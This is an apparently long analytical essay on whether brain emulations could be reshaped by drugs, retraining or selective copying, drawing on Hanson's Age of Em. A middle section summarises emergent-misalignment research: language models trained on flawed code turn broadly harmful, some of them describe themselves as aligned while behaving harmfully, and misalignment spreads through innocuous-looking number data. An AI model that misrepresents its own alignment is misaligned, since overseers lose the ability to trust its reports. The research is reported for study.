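Wireheading has a longer record in animals. *Dopamine and Beyond* credits Olds and Milner with showing that animals will work tirelessly for electrical stimulation of certain deep brain areas. Their discovery started the study of reward circuits, so researchers could manipulate these circuits before they understood them. Rats choose this stimulation over food and water. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* reports that they will run uphill over hurdles or endure electric shocks to reach the lever that delivers it, and may press it for 24 hours or more until they drop from exhaustion.

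Rewarding brain stimulation changes motivation more than anything else in this evidence, and it takes only one well-placed electrode. Its usefulness to an employer would depend on who controlled it. An em that controlled its own stimulation would probably keep triggering it, as the rats did, and ignore its work. If the employer controlled it, the em would want to do whatever triggered it. That could be good work, if the employer could recognise good work reliably and reward it every time. If the employer relied on a manager's ratings, the em would want high ratings and might find easier ways to get them than working well.

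### Why wants may be easier to change than skills

Across these cases, crude interventions change effort, desire and compulsion more readily than they improve healthy people's thinking. One likely reason is that brains use a few chemicals to adjust how strongly large areas respond, so a real or simulated drug can act on the whole system at once. A Parkinson's patient whose medication leads them to gamble can still understand the odds and make plans.

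Natural selection is probably another reason. If a little more of one chemical made people cleverer with no drawbacks, our ancestors would probably have evolved to make more of it. (There are exceptions, since some drawbacks, such as needing more food, don't apply to ems.) But selection shaped human motives to help people find mates, raise children and get along in a group, so there is no reason to expect those motives to suit an employer of ems. This follows from Hanson's own point that our behaviours exist because they helped our ancestors compete "in some prior context". The more an em's working life differs from that context, the more an employer could gain from a simple change of motive.

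Hanson still has a good reply when a motive is useful in ways that are hard to see. If ems find problems by daydreaming and affection holds their teams together, an employer who suppresses either will lose something that a one-hour test wouldn't show. But this gives employers a reason to keep a motive only while it remains useful, and the reason is stronger for managers and researchers than for ems who do one short task and end.

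### Changing many settings at once

A simulated drug would use controls that the brain's chemistry already provides. The owner of an emulation could also change every connection strength and every property of every simulated cell, which no drug can do. Suppose an engineer who doesn't know what these settings do changes many of them at random and keeps any emulation that still works. Whether this could succeed depends on how precisely the settings have to match.

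Neuroscientists have studied that question most closely in the stomatogastric ganglion of crabs and lobsters, a cluster of about thirty neurons that moves parts of the animal's stomach. Some of these neurons produce the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of them fire bursts in a fixed order. The rhythm depends on each cell's conductances, which determine how easily sodium, calcium, potassium and other ions pass through its membrane, and on the strength of each synapse.

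In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of this circuit. Each had three model neurons, but the types of cell and the strengths of the synapses varied. Roughly 2% produced a rhythm like those of real animals. These successful versions had surprisingly little in common. Two circuits could produce almost indistinguishable rhythms even when one had a strong synapse where the other had a weak one.

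Later work has supported this. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) describes model circuits that researchers evolved on a computer, selecting ones that all fired in the same order. Across these circuits, seven of the 15 settings ranged over more than 94% of the allowed values. *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018) reports that many of the settings that matter differ two- to sixfold between real crabs. Settings can vary this much partly because a circuit has many more settings than its output has features, so many combinations have to lead to the same output, as *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (2022) explains.

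Changing many of an em's settings at random would almost certainly ruin it, even if each change were nearly safe. Of the simulated circuits, 98% failed to match a real animal, and those had only three cells and a simple rhythm to produce. A brain has vastly more settings and has to do many things at once. Suppose, for illustration, that each random change has a 1% chance of ruining an em, regardless of any other changes. After 100 changes, about 37% of the ems would still work. After 1,000, only about one in 23,000 would.

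The real odds would be better than this for an engineer who moves in small steps, because one change can make up for another. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* studies this compensation in a crab model with 31 settings, and notes that neural systems can tolerate some changes but are highly sensitive to others. If the engineer makes a small change, discards the em when it fails and continues from the last one that worked, the accepted changes can add up to a large one, with a working em at every step. Computer evolution found the 15-setting circuits in roughly this way.

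But such a search needs a way to measure success. In the crab circuit, software can check the order and timing of the bursts in moments. An engineer who wants an em to be more loyal or better at law has to put it through long tests, and the robustness that makes a small change safe may also make its effect too small to detect. The search would therefore be slow unless the engineer could calculate which way to move each setting, as gradient-based training does for artificial neural networks.

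*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) reports that the crab's pyloric rhythm tolerates changes to synapses better than changes to the cells' own properties. But synapses in the human cortex hold much of what a person has learned, so an em could lose a decade of memories and still produce healthy rhythms. The crab work is therefore better evidence that a changed em would keep running than that it would stay the same person.

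### Hidden differences

Two circuits that produce the same rhythm can respond differently when conditions change. Marder describes experiments that altered the temperature, acidity and potassium around the crabs' neurons. All the animals coped remarkably well with large changes, but under extreme ones their circuits "crashed", which revealed differences between animals that the normal rhythm had hidden.

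An em that had gone through many small accepted edits might pass every test its employer had thought to run, and then react to betrayal, isolation or the news of its replacement in a way the original would not have.

Differences between individuals also limit how widely an owner could use a successful edit. A change that makes one em calmer might do nothing in an em from another person, whose brain produces the same behaviour through different settings. Similarly, in the drug trials, the same pill helped some people's work and harmed others'. This is hardly a problem within a clan, because copies of the same saved file start with identical settings.

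Natural selection could protect brains only against disturbances that animals met. Brains cope with ageing, minor injury, unfamiliar places and, in crabs, changes in the water. None of our ancestors lived through an instant doubling of one receptor's response throughout the brain, or the deliberate weakening of a particular set of synapses, so no defence against these could be selected for. This is a serious objection to taking reassurance from the crabs' resilience, and the human evidence supports it. Our ancestors never met a drug that acts on dopamine receptors every day for years, or an electrode in the reward system, and these produce some of the largest changes of motive on record.

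A lack of protection makes a mind easier to ruin as well as easier to change, so owners might still not get what they wanted. Brains may also counteract edits they have no specific defense against. Neurons adjust their own properties to keep their activity within limits, and an accurate em would have to reproduce this. A simulated stimulant might then lose its effect over weeks as the simulated cells adapted. An owner could switch that adaptation off, though the effect on learning is unknown, or use spurs, which would end before their cells had time to adapt.

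### Which edits look easy

The easiest edits are probably those that make a broad drive stronger or weaker. Drugs and electrodes already do this to wakefulness, effort, sexual desire and the pursuit of reward, even though they are crude tools used with little theory. Euphoria is also easy to produce. In *Effects of methamphetamine on two measures of reward* (Molla, DeBrosse and colleagues, 2025), a single dose of methamphetamine raised euphoria and sense of well-being among 88 healthy adults, compared with a placebo. Most of these changes would alter an em's motives but leave it within the human range, with its human mechanisms still running.

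Making an excellent worker much better at thinking looks hard. The drugs people take to think better give healthy adults small gains at best, and may make the most capable ones think worse. Improving a worker by randomly changing many settings looks even harder, unless the engineer has a quick test and can take small steps.

Much less is known about precise edits to a single attitude. No drug removes a person's resentment at being replaced without affecting the rest of their pride, and the patient who came to love Johnny Cash acquired that taste by accident. It is also unclear how any edit would hold up over a career. Most of the drug experiments lasted hours or weeks, and in the one study cited here that followed people for years, the problems grew with the length of treatment.

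An owner might not need the precise edit, however. Reducing negative emotion in general, as paroxetine seems to have done slightly in a few dozen healthy volunteers, could be enough to stop an em resenting its successor. That would be a broader change than the owner wanted, and the em would lose more of its human psychology.

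## Could an emulation be retrained like an artificial neural network?

Engineers routinely change systems they don't understand. A large language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and nobody knows what most of them do. Training can still make the model more polite, better at arithmetic or more likely to refuse a request. Hanson's complexity argument works only if poor understanding prevents useful change, and in artificial networks it clearly doesn't. During training, software calculates which way to adjust every parameter, so engineers don't have to rely on blind trial and error, which would probably be a slow way to alter an em.

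### How the training works

Most artificial networks learn by gradient descent. For an em that gave poor legal advice, the method would have four steps:

1. Give the em some legal questions and reduce the faults in its answers to one number, the error.
2. Calculate, for every parameter, how the error would change if that parameter alone rose slightly. This rate of change is the parameter's gradient.
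3. Move each parameter a little in whichever direction lowers the error.
4. Repeat with new questions until the error stops falling.

Step three replaces a parameter *w* with *w* − *η* × ∂*E*/∂*w*, where *E* is the error and *η* is a small step size. With a step size of 0.1 and a gradient of 0.5, a synapse's strength would change from 2.0 to 1.95, and nobody would need to know what the synapse is for to calculate this.

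Step two would take far too long if the engineer had to change one parameter at a time and rerun the em after each change. Backpropagation avoids this by working backwards from the error through the whole calculation, which gives every gradient in one pass. Deistler, Kadhim and colleagues (2025) did this in *Jaxley* for a network of 2,000 detailed model neurons. Simulating a fifth of a second of activity took 21 seconds on one graphics chip, and computing gradients for all 3.2 million parameters took 144 seconds. Testing the parameters one by one would have taken more than two years.

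They also compared gradient descent with a genetic algorithm, which varies sets of parameters and keeps the best. When a model neuron had a couple of dozen parameters, both methods found good fits. With 1,390 parameters, gradient descent succeeded within 100 rounds, while the genetic algorithm's error was still about a hundred times higher after 500. An em would have trillions of parameters, so gradient descent's advantage could matter a great deal.

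### What an em would need

Gradient descent works only if the model is differentiable, meaning that a small change in a parameter produces a small change in the output that software can calculate. Spikes are an obstacle because a simple model neuron either fires or stays silent, so nudging a parameter usually changes nothing and the gradient is zero. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes the usual remedy, a surrogate gradient. The neurons still spike when the network runs, but the backward calculation treats each spike as a smooth rise. Engineers have used this method to train spiking networks on large image-recognition tests.

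Spiking makes training more awkward but doesn't prevent it. Models that track the flow of ions change smoothly even during a spike. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *BrainFuse* that training neurons modelled this way took only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as long as training simple spiking ones. Deistler and colleagues trained a detailed network with about 106,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, and it got 94.2% of new examples right.

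Long delays are harder to handle. To link a synapse to a mistake made an hour later, backpropagation has to trace the synapse's effects through every time step in between. Deistler and colleagues used 20,000 steps to train a network on a task lasting half a second. At that resolution, one minute of an em's life would take 2.4 million steps. They fit recordings up to a second long and describe fitting longer ones as challenging.

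An engineer could partly avoid this with reinforcement learning, in which software makes the em's choices more likely if they earn high scores. The score can come from any source, including a customer's rating, and the software doesn't need to work out how events in the outside world produced it. But if the score arrives at the end of a week, the em has made thousands of choices, and the software needs many repeats of that week to identify which ones mattered.

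The engineer also needs a measurable target. An em's answers to legal questions can be scored when the correct answers are known, but good judgement or loyalty over a career can't be scored this way. Deistler and colleagues point out that gradient descent needs a single measure of error, which causes trouble when different tasks call for different settings. An employer who wants an em to be competent, honest and pleasant would have to decide how much of one quality to trade for another.

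Brain chemistry and slow learning are the least understood requirements. Zanichelli and colleagues leave out both non-neuronal cells and neuromodulation, the chemical adjustment of whole groups of neurons, when they estimate what running an em would require. Engineers usually finish training an artificial network before they use it, while a brain's synapses never stop changing, so a retrained em would keep learning from experience and might return to old habits. Its owner could freeze the synapses, but then the em couldn't form memories. The 2026 essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a frozen emulation would behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes, which would be too short even for most spurs.

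Computing power looks like a smaller problem, at least for an owner who can already afford to run ems. In Deistler and colleagues' tests, calculating the gradients took between 3 and 20 times as much computation as running the simulation. If that ratio held for an em, a thousand one-minute exercises would take as much computation as running the em for about two days to two weeks, which is very little for an owner planning to make a million copies.

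The first owners might get the training software with the emulation. If the builders fit the emulation to recordings using gradients across the whole brain, an owner would only have to replace the recordings with a different target to retrain it. If the builders instead set each cell's properties from laboratory measurements, someone would have to write the training software separately.

### Trained flies

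The closest biological evidence comes from models of the fruit fly. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of the fly's motion-detecting pathways with 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. The connectome determined the model's wiring, but not the cells' response times, their resting voltages or the strength of individual synapses. The researchers assumed that cells of the same type are alike, which reduced these unknowns to 734 parameters. They then used gradient descent to train the model to estimate movement in video clips.

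The researchers gave the model no recordings of neural activity, but its cells came to behave much like real ones. Earlier experiments had shown whether each of 32 cell types responds more strongly when light brightens or when it dims. The researchers trained 50 versions of the model, and the ten best, taken together, correctly predicted the response of all 32 types. So training can make a brain's wiring do a chosen job without anyone first working out how the wiring does it.

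The 50 versions did not all work the same way, however. One type of cell detects upward motion in real flies. In some versions it responded most to upward motion, in others to downward motion, and in others it had no preferred direction. The average errors of these three groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so a version could perform almost as well when an important type of cell detected the opposite direction. If ems are similar, an owner who judged a retrained em only by its work could not tell whether it still used human mechanisms.

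Inspecting the cells might not reveal the change either. When Deistler and colleagues trained a network to recognize digits, the overall spread of its parameter values barely changed. But training had altered individual connections, and resetting groups of parameters to their starting values made the network perform worse, sometimes no better than guessing.

Researchers have since trained models of the whole fly brain. In *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026) kept the wiring fixed and adjusted only the strengths of existing synapses and the neurons' thresholds. The model distinguished blue circles from yellow ones 92% of the time before training and close to 100% after it. It distinguished circles from stars only 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Randomly rewired networks reached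 70%, mainly because they had far more long connections, which an animal needs energy to grow and maintain. The fly's evolved wiring did better only when the rewired networks had to keep their connections equally short. An em doesn't have this biological constraint, so its wiring may not be the best available for its work.

*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the connectome to control a simulated fly's body. The model learned to walk, turn and fly by imitating an existing controller and then through reinforcement learning. On the sharpest turns, its average heading error was 8.3 degrees, compared with 13.6 for a model with shuffled wiring and 13.9 for an ordinary network. The real wiring helped, though the shuffled model also learned to walk. The researchers also trained parts that no fly has, including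 a small network that determines how every neuron updates its state, and some of the skill may come from those parts.

These teams trained unknown parameters until the model did something useful. None of them took a working copy of one particular fly and changed its habits. An em's owner would start with a mind that already works, and would need to know how changing one part through training would affect the rest.

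### Narrow training and general character

Language models provide the best evidence on that, because engineers often retrain a finished model for a single purpose. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a well-behaved model on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that the model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. It gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

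Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and others have reproduced it. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) repeated the training on one of the original models and found that 6.6% of its coherent answers were misaligned, compared with 4.7% in the first study. If retraining an em for one narrow job also made its character slightly worse, an employer who copied the em would copy that change along with the new skill.

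Nadaf describes two explanations for why training a language model on deliberately bad code changes its behaviour on every subject. The first is that the model has already learned to imitate many kinds of author. Deliberately bad code is evidence of a malicious author, so the model learns to write as one whatever the subject. The second is that some of the parameters that help produce bad code also affect unrelated behaviour, so optimisation changes both. The difference matters for ems because the first explanation requires a mind with many characters to choose from, while the second could apply to any network trained by gradient descent, including an em.

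To test them, Nadaf gave an untouched model the same text twice, describing the speaker first as reckless and then as cautious, and recorded how its internal activity differed. The differences were similar across four unrelated subjects. Blocking this shared pattern during harmful training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the untouched model raised them to as much as 45.4%. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, likewise found that harmful training strengthened existing features linked to deception, manipulation and sarcasm in four models. Strengthening individual features directly produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

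These results favour the first explanation but don't settle the matter. Nadaf's block also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have just prevented the training from working. When Nadaf trained models on flawed code, those trained on the supposedly harmless classroom version gave at least as many misaligned answers as those trained on the other version.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea of a general evil character. They found that a model gave more evil answers the more closely a question resembled its training data. The average rank correlation between evilness and distance from the training data was −0.73. They also found no single direction of misalignment that carried over from one trained model to another. If they are right, retraining an em to mislead customers might also make it mislead colleagues,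 since the situations are similar, but have less effect on how it treats its friends.

An owner could not rely on the em to report the change. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained a model on six kinds of harmful material, such as risky financial advice. Some of the models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, but others behaved harmfully and still described themselves as aligned AI systems. Training data that looks harmless can also be unsafe. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a model can become misaligned by training on number sequences from a misaligned model, even after researchers remove numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

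### Moving one trait at a time

Engineers can also shift a language model's character without retraining it. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors for this purpose in 2025, and *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) explains them and tests them more widely. To make a vector for flattery, for example, researchers have the model answer questions under instructions to flatter, and again under instructions not to. They average the model's internal activity under each set of instructions, then subtract the second average from the first. Adding a multiple of this difference to the model's activity as it runs makes the model flatter more, and subtracting it should make the model flatter less.

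Zeng and colleagues tried this with 53 traits in two models. In the first model, 28 traits became stronger when pushed, 24 were already strong and one resisted. In the second, 18 became stronger, 29 were already strong and six resisted. The second model refused to produce the examples needed for an "evil" vector, but a vector taken from a retrained version of it still worked. Pushing two traits at once sometimes weakened both, so the vectors don't act independently.

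The vectors also help predict what training will do. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), the 2025 research found that how far training moved a model along a vector correlated strongly with how much of the trait the model then showed. The researchers proposed using this correlation to flag suspicious data before training.

An engineer could start two runs of an em from the same saved copy, have the em resent its successor in one and accept it in the other, and record every simulated cell. The difference between the recordings would be a candidate vector for resentment, found without gradients or a theory of resentment. Applying the vector might change a single attitude precisely, which drugs and electrodes don't do. But nobody knows whether attitudes in a human brain correspond to such simple directions, and if the vector were applied for weeks, the brain's own adjustments might cancel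 its effect.

### Why a brain may respond differently

The most important difference is probably that a language model contains many characters, while a scanned brain has mostly learned to be one person. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and mapped the internal activity for each. In the one model they could check, the map was almost the same before any training to act as an assistant. They conclude that assistant training only loosely ties a model to its usual character. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) similarly found that persona vectors form early, while the model is still learning to predict text, and that they can steer the finished model.

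A small push can therefore bring out a character that a language model already has. People can imagine and imitate others too, but an actor who plays a murderer every night doesn't usually become one. We should expect emergent misalignment to be weaker in ems if it is mainly a switch between characters, but not if it is mainly a by-product of optimisation.

Artificial networks are also easier to train because engineers chose their structure, starting weights and the signals between their units partly to suit gradient descent, while a brain grew under other constraints. The fly models suggest that a brain's wiring doesn't rule out such training, but they are tiny compared with a human brain, and their tasks last seconds at most.

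On this evidence, training an em in a short skill with a clear score looks feasible once someone has a differentiable model of its brain. Nobody has shown that training could change a lasting motive without changing the rest of the person, but the evidence gives little reason to think that a poor understanding of the brain would by itself prevent this.

### If capable AI comes first

Hanson assumed that ems would arrive well before human-level AI, so the people studying his early ems would get little help from machines. If highly capable AI comes first, it could do much of the research needed to build an em and then study it.

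*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a human emulation would still take about a year or more after artificial general intelligence arrives. AI could almost eliminate some of the work, such as correcting maps of neurons. Human experts spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron doing this for one small piece of cortex, a rate that would come to about 300 billion hours for a whole brain. Physical work is harder to speed up. Scanning a brain within a year would take about 16,000 microscopes, and the builders would also have to grow neurons for experiments and test the whole process on mice. The essay's minimum estimate is roughly six months, if almost everything works the first time.

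It says the main scientific uncertainty is the rules by which synapses change over hours and days. Getting them right would almost certainly require understanding how genes, proteins, hormones and sleep affect learning. Builders who succeeded would know much more about changing a brain than Hanson expected, but they couldn't tell from that knowledge which connections make a particular person loyal.

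AI could also write the differentiable simulation, propose edits, run them on saved copies and grade the results. The language-model experiments already depend on AI judges, which score far more answers than a person could read. An AI judge could turn a vague aim such as "more patient with customers" into a score that gradient descent can improve. The em would then learn whatever behavior the judge scored highly, even where the score was wrong.

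Builders in a hurry might use machine learning to fill gaps in the emulation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that this could produce something that resembles a human for thirty seconds and then slowly diverges as its artificial learning rules take effect. Even small errors in those rules could change the em's psychology. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the em might resemble a person who had taken a drug for years, still recognisable but with a different personality and different emotional control. It would have begun to drift from human psychology before anyone edited it.

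Capable AI could also remove much of the commercial reason for editing. The same essay estimates that running one em at human speed would take the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If AI can do the same job on far less hardware, few employers would choose an em for ordinary work, however well they could train it. Those who still wanted one might want it because it was human, perhaps for advice they could trust, and they would have reason to keep it human.

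Lu and colleagues found that language models drifted from their usual character in some conversations, especially with emotionally distressed users. Keeping the models' internal activity along one direction within its normal range reduced harmful answers without making the models less capable. An emulation's owner could try something similar, using recordings made soon after the scan to define the normal range. But people change as they learn, so a limit strict enough to stop all drift might also stop the emulation from growing as a person would.

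## How far would choosing whom to copy change the population?

Even without editing or retraining any ems, owners could decide what most ems were like by choosing whom to scan and which scans to copy. Hanson expects this choice to be extremely narrow, with most wages going to about 1,000 clans, each descended from one person. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of his book, puts the possible size of a clan in the billions or even trillions, so nearly the whole em population would descend from about 1,000 people.

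### The top thousand

A rough calculation shows how unusual those founders could be. Suppose each of the 8 billion people alive had a score for how productive their copies would be, and the scores followed a normal distribution (a bell curve). About two-thirds of people would then score within one standard deviation of the average. The top 1,000, or one person in 8 million, would all score at least about 5.2 standard deviations above the average, and their mean score would be about 5.3 standard deviations above it.

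Choosing people for productivity also changes any trait correlated with it. If the relationship is linear, the founders' average on the trait shifts by 5.3 standard deviations times the trait's correlation with the productivity score. Even a modest correlation of 0.3, where the trait accounts for only 9% of the variation in productivity, would shift the founders' average by about 1.6 standard deviations.

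| Correlation with productivity | Shift in the founders' average (standard deviations) | People today who score below the average founder | Founders who score below today's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 99.6% | 0.1% |

These figures depend heavily on the shape of the curve at its far end, where nobody has data. Under a Laplace distribution, which has thicker tails than a normal distribution, the top 1,000 would average about 11.5 standard deviations above the mean, and a trait correlated 0.3 with the score would shift by 3.4 standard deviations. If productivity had a ceiling, with people spread evenly below it, nobody could be more than 1.7 standard deviations above average, and the trait would shift by only 0.5.

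The assumption that the relationship is linear is also a guess. Agreeableness might help an ordinary worker keep a job but make no difference among the best surgeons or programmers. A correlation measured in ordinary workers would then overstate the shift.

The number of candidates matters less than one might expect. Owners would have to choose from volunteers, not everyone on Earth. If they chose the best 1,000 of a million volunteers, the founders would still average 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the trait would shift by 1.0. Poor tests would weaken selection as much as a small pool would. If an employer's test correlated at only 0.5 with the copies' actual productivity, the shifts in the table would roughly halve.

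### Unusual people, but possible ones

Small shifts on several traits together make a person rare. If three unrelated traits each had a correlation of 0.3 with productivity, only about one person in 6,000 today would score as high on all three as the average founder. An em might find a random human strikingly lazy, moody or disorganised.

But every founder is a real person, so an accurate emulation of them has a combination of traits within the human range, not just individual traits within it. Choosing founders also leaves the mechanisms of human psychology unchanged.

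Human motives are less secure, because a motive can be human and still be very rare. If one person in a million truly wouldn't mind being replaced, there would be 8,000 such people, eight times as many as the em economy needs for its founders. If owners could find them, and enough of them were good workers, owners could build a whole workforce by copying them, without altering any minds. The replacement argument would then fail for nearly every em.

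### Would owners choose docile people?

Hanson and his colleague, the economist Bryan Caplan, argued about this in the summer of 2016. On Econlib, an economics website, Caplan asked why ems wouldn't mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who would serve their employers without complaint. In an assessment of the book, also on Econlib (2016), he concluded that ems would differ only modestly from other kinds of AI. If he is right, an em is a poor middle case, because it tells us little about how a more typical human mind would respond to life as software.

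In *Hanson's Predictions*, on Bet On It, Caplan checked five random pages of Hanson's book and explained what he meant by "robot-like". The ems he had in mind would be upset by doing a bad job for their owners, not by events in their own lives. They would have little role for disagreement, make no excuses and not have much personality "in a human sense". He judged about 80% of the claims on those pages wrong. Hanson recounted in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, and got 63%, or 31% without the disagreements that came from seeing ems as robot-like. Much of the forecast therefore depends on what kind of person the owners would choose.

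Choosing whom to copy couldn't by itself produce the ems Caplan describes. Even the most docile person alive presumably grieves for a parent and gets irritated by a neighbour. To get a worker upset only by bad work, an owner would probably have to edit or retrain someone. But a less extreme workforce, made up of real people who rarely complain and care little about being replaced, would be enough to weaken the comparison with AI.

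Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that workers have already varied a lot in how hard they work and how submissive they are. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week. Workers in rich countries today accept more ranking and open dominance at work than most foragers or farmers would have. We still understand people in the past by comparing them with ourselves, and Hanson thinks the same will work for ems. This is good evidence that long hours and obedience don't make people incomprehensible, but it is weaker evidence about ems, because the 19th-century workers were most of the men in three countries, while an owner could pick founders from the far end of the range.

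### Is docility worth paying for?

Hanson's main objection is that docile people don't make the best workers. He thinks the best guide to ems is the most productive people alive now, and the ones he knows are not remotely robot-like. He also used dozens of articles on what makes workers productive, and none claimed that robot-like workers do best in modern jobs.

In *The Future of Slavery*, another post on his blog, he also looked up how docility relates to the five broad personality traits. Psychologists group docility with passivity, which is associated mainly with neuroticism, and to some extent with agreeableness and low openness. Of these traits, only agreeableness would help in most jobs. On this evidence, choosing people purely for productivity might make ems less docile than humans.

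Caplan answers that an owner cares about profit as well as output. In a later Econlib post, he argued that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend anything on frightening them into compliance. Slave owners used to send rebellious slaves to "breakers" for this reason. Hanson found no data on how docility affected slave prices in the American South, but he found that buyers paid more for a slave with a guarantee against running away, which suggests they valued at least one form of compliance.

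An owner might be able to select for both docility and productivity. Suppose the two are unrelated and both follow the normal curve. The owner could take the most productive person in every 10,000, which gives 800,000 people worldwide, and then keep the 1,000 most docile of them. These founders would average about 4.0 standard deviations above the mean in productivity and 3.3 in docility. If the owner ignored docility, the averages would be 5.3 for productivity and zero for docility. The disagreement is therefore about whether a very large gain in docility is worth giving up some output. The answer probably differs between jobs, because managers have to contradict people, unlike an em who spends an hour checking invoices.

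### The argument about slavery

Caplan expects most ems to be slaves as well as docile, for reasons he set out in July 2016. He argued that most people wouldn't see ems as human, so the law wouldn't protect them, and that the humans who controlled the first scans would follow their own interests. He thinks the only self-interested reason not to treat workers as slaves is that owners can't tell how much each one could do. Copying would remove that problem, because an owner could run a few dozen copies of an em, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, and punish any other copy that did worse.

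Hanson doubts that fear would get good work out of emulations. He thinks threats of pain help only with routine physical labour, and that people who have to think carefully or take the initiative need other motives. Caplan replied on Econlib that the research Hanson relied on concerns workers who can quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't, and they built a bomb quickly in fear for their lives. But Caplan admits this is a single case, and there is no comparison group. The scientists may also have wanted their country to have the bomb, so it's hard to say how much the fear added.

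A test on a few dozen copies would also reveal less than Caplan suggests. It would measure what an em can do in a short, desperate effort on a task that somebody can score. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, pointed out that a human owner who checked once a day would see an ordinary em worker only about once every three or four years of the em's time. The owner could employ fast ems as overseers, but would then need some way to check the overseers.

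The historical evidence supports Hanson less than he claimed. He wrote that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, and made up about 10% of people in the Roman Empire and the American South. Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, corrected the Southern figure to a range from at least 25% in Tennessee to as much as 57% in South Carolina. Slave owners were also limited to the people they could get through war, trade or birth, and could not choose one person from a whole population and make a million copies.

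Hanson's stronger historical point is that owners treated slaves differently depending on their jobs. They used close control and threats in mines, galleys and cotton fields, where the work was simple. Slaves with complex jobs more often had some freedom over how they worked and could keep part of what they earned. Hanson expects most em jobs to be complex, so he thinks owners would gain little more from full control than from ordinary debt.

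Hanson also told Gizmodo that slavery offers little profit when wages are near subsistence, but his own figures make this doubtful. In *The Age of Em*, he expects wages "near subsistence", meaning that almost all would fall within roughly a factor of four of the cost of running an em. If an em earned twice its running costs, an owner who paid only those costs would keep half its wages.

In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson also argues that people will volunteer for a fatal scan only if they expect decent treatment for their copies. This would protect the first ems for a while, but he concedes that if the law allowed slavery and even one productive em became a slave, copies of that em could fill every slave job.

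Free ems would also be selected for compliance, so slavery matters less to the human-mind premise than this heated exchange suggests. When wages barely cover running costs, people who agree to be copied on those terms will have many more copies than people who refuse. Eventually, most ems would come from people who don't much mind the terms of em life. Caplan is probably right that ems would become more compliant, even if nobody owns them, but Hanson is probably right that they would still have recognisable personalities.

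### What breeding did to foxes

Animal breeders have long changed temperament by choosing parents, without knowing how a brain produces it. They can predict the result of one round with the breeder's equation:

*R* = *h*² × *S*

*S*, the selection differential, is the gap between the chosen parents' average and the whole population's. *R*, the response, is how far the next generation's average moves. The heritability, *h*², is the share of the differences between individuals that comes from genetic effects parents reliably pass on. If the chosen parents score 10 points above average and heritability is 0.3, their offspring will average 3 points above. The other 7 points came from things like upbringing and luck, which the offspring don't inherit.

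The best-known experiment of this kind began in Novosibirsk in 1959. The geneticist Dmitri Belyaev wanted to know whether breeding for tameness alone could turn foxes into something like dogs. According to the University of Illinois' *History of The Fox Domestication Project*, he started with 130 farm-bred foxes, chosen because they avoided people least. *The silver fox domestication experiment* (Dugatkin 2018) reports that his team scored hundreds of foxes in each generation and bred from the tamest 10%.

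By the sixth generation, some of the foxes licked the researchers' hands, wagged their tails when people came and whined when they left. Lyudmila Trut, who has led the work almost from the start, reports in Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* that these "elite" foxes made up 2% of the sixth generation and about 70% by the time she wrote, more than fifty years into the project. The Illinois history gives 18% for the tenth generation. Dugatkin reports that by the fifteenth generation, stress hormone levels were about half those of wild foxes.

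A comparison in Finland supports the main result. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* describes a test that compared ordinary farm foxes with foxes from a line bred for tameness for more than 30 generations. The foxes bred for tameness were more willing to take food from a person's hand, and had less of the stress hormone cortisol before and after someone caught and restrained them. The groups were small, with nine to 19 animals in each.

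Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced Belyaev's founding foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes in captivity since the 1880s, although popular accounts often say he began with wild foxes. The Canadian foxes were unusually friendly, and a photograph from 1922 shows a fur-trade promoter holding one. So Belyaev's team was probably making existing traits more common, which would explain why the foxes changed so quickly. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* draws the same conclusion from the speed of change in the first ten generations.

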